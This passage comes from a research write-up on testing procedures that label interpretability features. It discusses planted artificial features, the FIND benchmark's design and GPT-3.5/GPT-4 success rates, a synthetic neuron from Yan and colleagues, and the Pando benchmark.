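A random direction can also track something real because it partly aligns with many of the model's own directions. A cleaner test assigns a real feature's activations to randomly chosen texts. This artificial feature is active as often and as strongly as the original but has no pattern, so a procedure that finds a working label for it is faulty.

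A researcher could test the procedure on a pattern outside one labeler's vocabulary. For a neuron that detects komondors, they could delete "komondor" from CLIP-Dissect's word list and compare its label with one from a labeler that writes freely. The procedure should report one wrong label. Restoring the word should then remove the disagreement and confirm the cause, which is rarely possible with real features. For language models, the researcher could tell one labeler to name only topics and give it a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

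The wording outcome is the easiest to plant, since the second label can be a paraphrase of the first.

The results should include how often the procedure confuses each cause with each of the others, because even a small error rate can make many of its diagnoses wrong. Suppose that 10% of disputed features have two meanings, and that the procedure finds 90% of these but also reports two meanings for 10% of the rest. In 1,000 disputed features, it would report two meanings for 90 that have them and 90 that don't, so half of these reports would be false.

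### FIND, a benchmark with known answers

The nearest precedent for such a test is *FIND*, by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023). They wrote more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions and had language models work out what each one did. Most of the functions operate on numbers or strings of letters, but 200 imitate neurons that respond to concepts. Of these, 140 respond to one concept, such as road transport, and 60 respond to either of two, such as winter sports or botany.

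A language model called Vicuna plays the part of the neuron. It receives a word and an instruction to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if not. The neuron's activation is

$$s=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had associated with the concept averaged 0.85, and words associated with other concepts averaged 0.08.

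In one run, a GPT-4 agent began with everyday words, got a high value only for "car", and then tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, but the true concept was road transport.

A second model grades each description by choosing which of three words (or input-output pairs) it fits, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues preferred this to comparing descriptions directly because GPT-4 had judged that "transportation" and "road transportation" described the same function.

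They also varied the evidence. Labelers chose their own inputs, received ten inputs of which two were relevant, or received the ten and then experimented further. These are the success rates for concepts and for factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital:

| Evidence | GPT-3.5: concepts | GPT-3.5: relations | GPT-4: concepts | GPT-4: relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own inputs | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
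| Ten supplied inputs | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Supplied inputs, then own | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Both labelers are years out of date, but comparing the rows is still informative. On concepts, supplying the inputs raised GPT-4's success rate by 0.33 and GPT-3.5's by 0.42. When both had the supplied inputs, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the rate by only 0.08. In this test, where the right answers were known, the evidence affected success on concepts more than the choice of labeler did. The agents tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which give no information about a function for arachnids.

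The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. Some relations had planted exceptions, such as a function that gives every country's capital except in South America. The labelers almost never found these exceptions, yet their descriptions scored slightly higher than those for relations without exceptions, because only two of the ten test items fell under the exception. An SAE feature that fails on a few arbitrary words poses the same problem, and this result suggests that an agent's own experiments may not find those words.

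The grading also penalizes missing meanings only lightly. If the correct test words for a two-concept function come equally from both concepts, a description that names only one concept would get all of that concept's words right and a third of the others by guessing, for a score of about 0.67.

FIND grades one labeler at a time, so its success rates don't show how often or why two labelers disagree about the same function. But researchers could run two labelers on its 60 two-concept functions and 140 single-concept ones, and check whether the procedure reports two meanings only for the two-concept functions. Passing this test would still be a minimum requirement, as Schwettmann and colleagues say of FIND itself, because Vicuna imitates neurons by following a written instruction, unlike the real features a labeler would have to describe.

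Later work has planted known answers at other points in the process. Yan and colleagues tested scores on an artificial neuron whose concept is present in 0.2% of inputs. Its activation averages 1 when the concept is present (standard deviation 0.2) and 0 when it is absent (standard deviation 0.5). This neuron is useful for checking how quickly a score settles as the sample grows, but it would be an odd test for a labeler. Inputs without the concept are so common that they make up about 96% of those with activations above 1, so a labeler shown the strongest examples would mostly see inputs that lack the concept.

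*Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a forum post, describes language models trained to make decisions by known rules. An agent then used interpretability tools to predict the models' decisions on new cases. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, or a false one, methods based on gradients (how the output changes with small changes inside the model) beat predictions made from inputs and outputs alone, while the other interpretability methods struggled to do so. Knowing the rule for a whole model makes it possible to test whether a set of labels helps anyone predict what the model will do, though it doesn't reveal what any single feature should be called.
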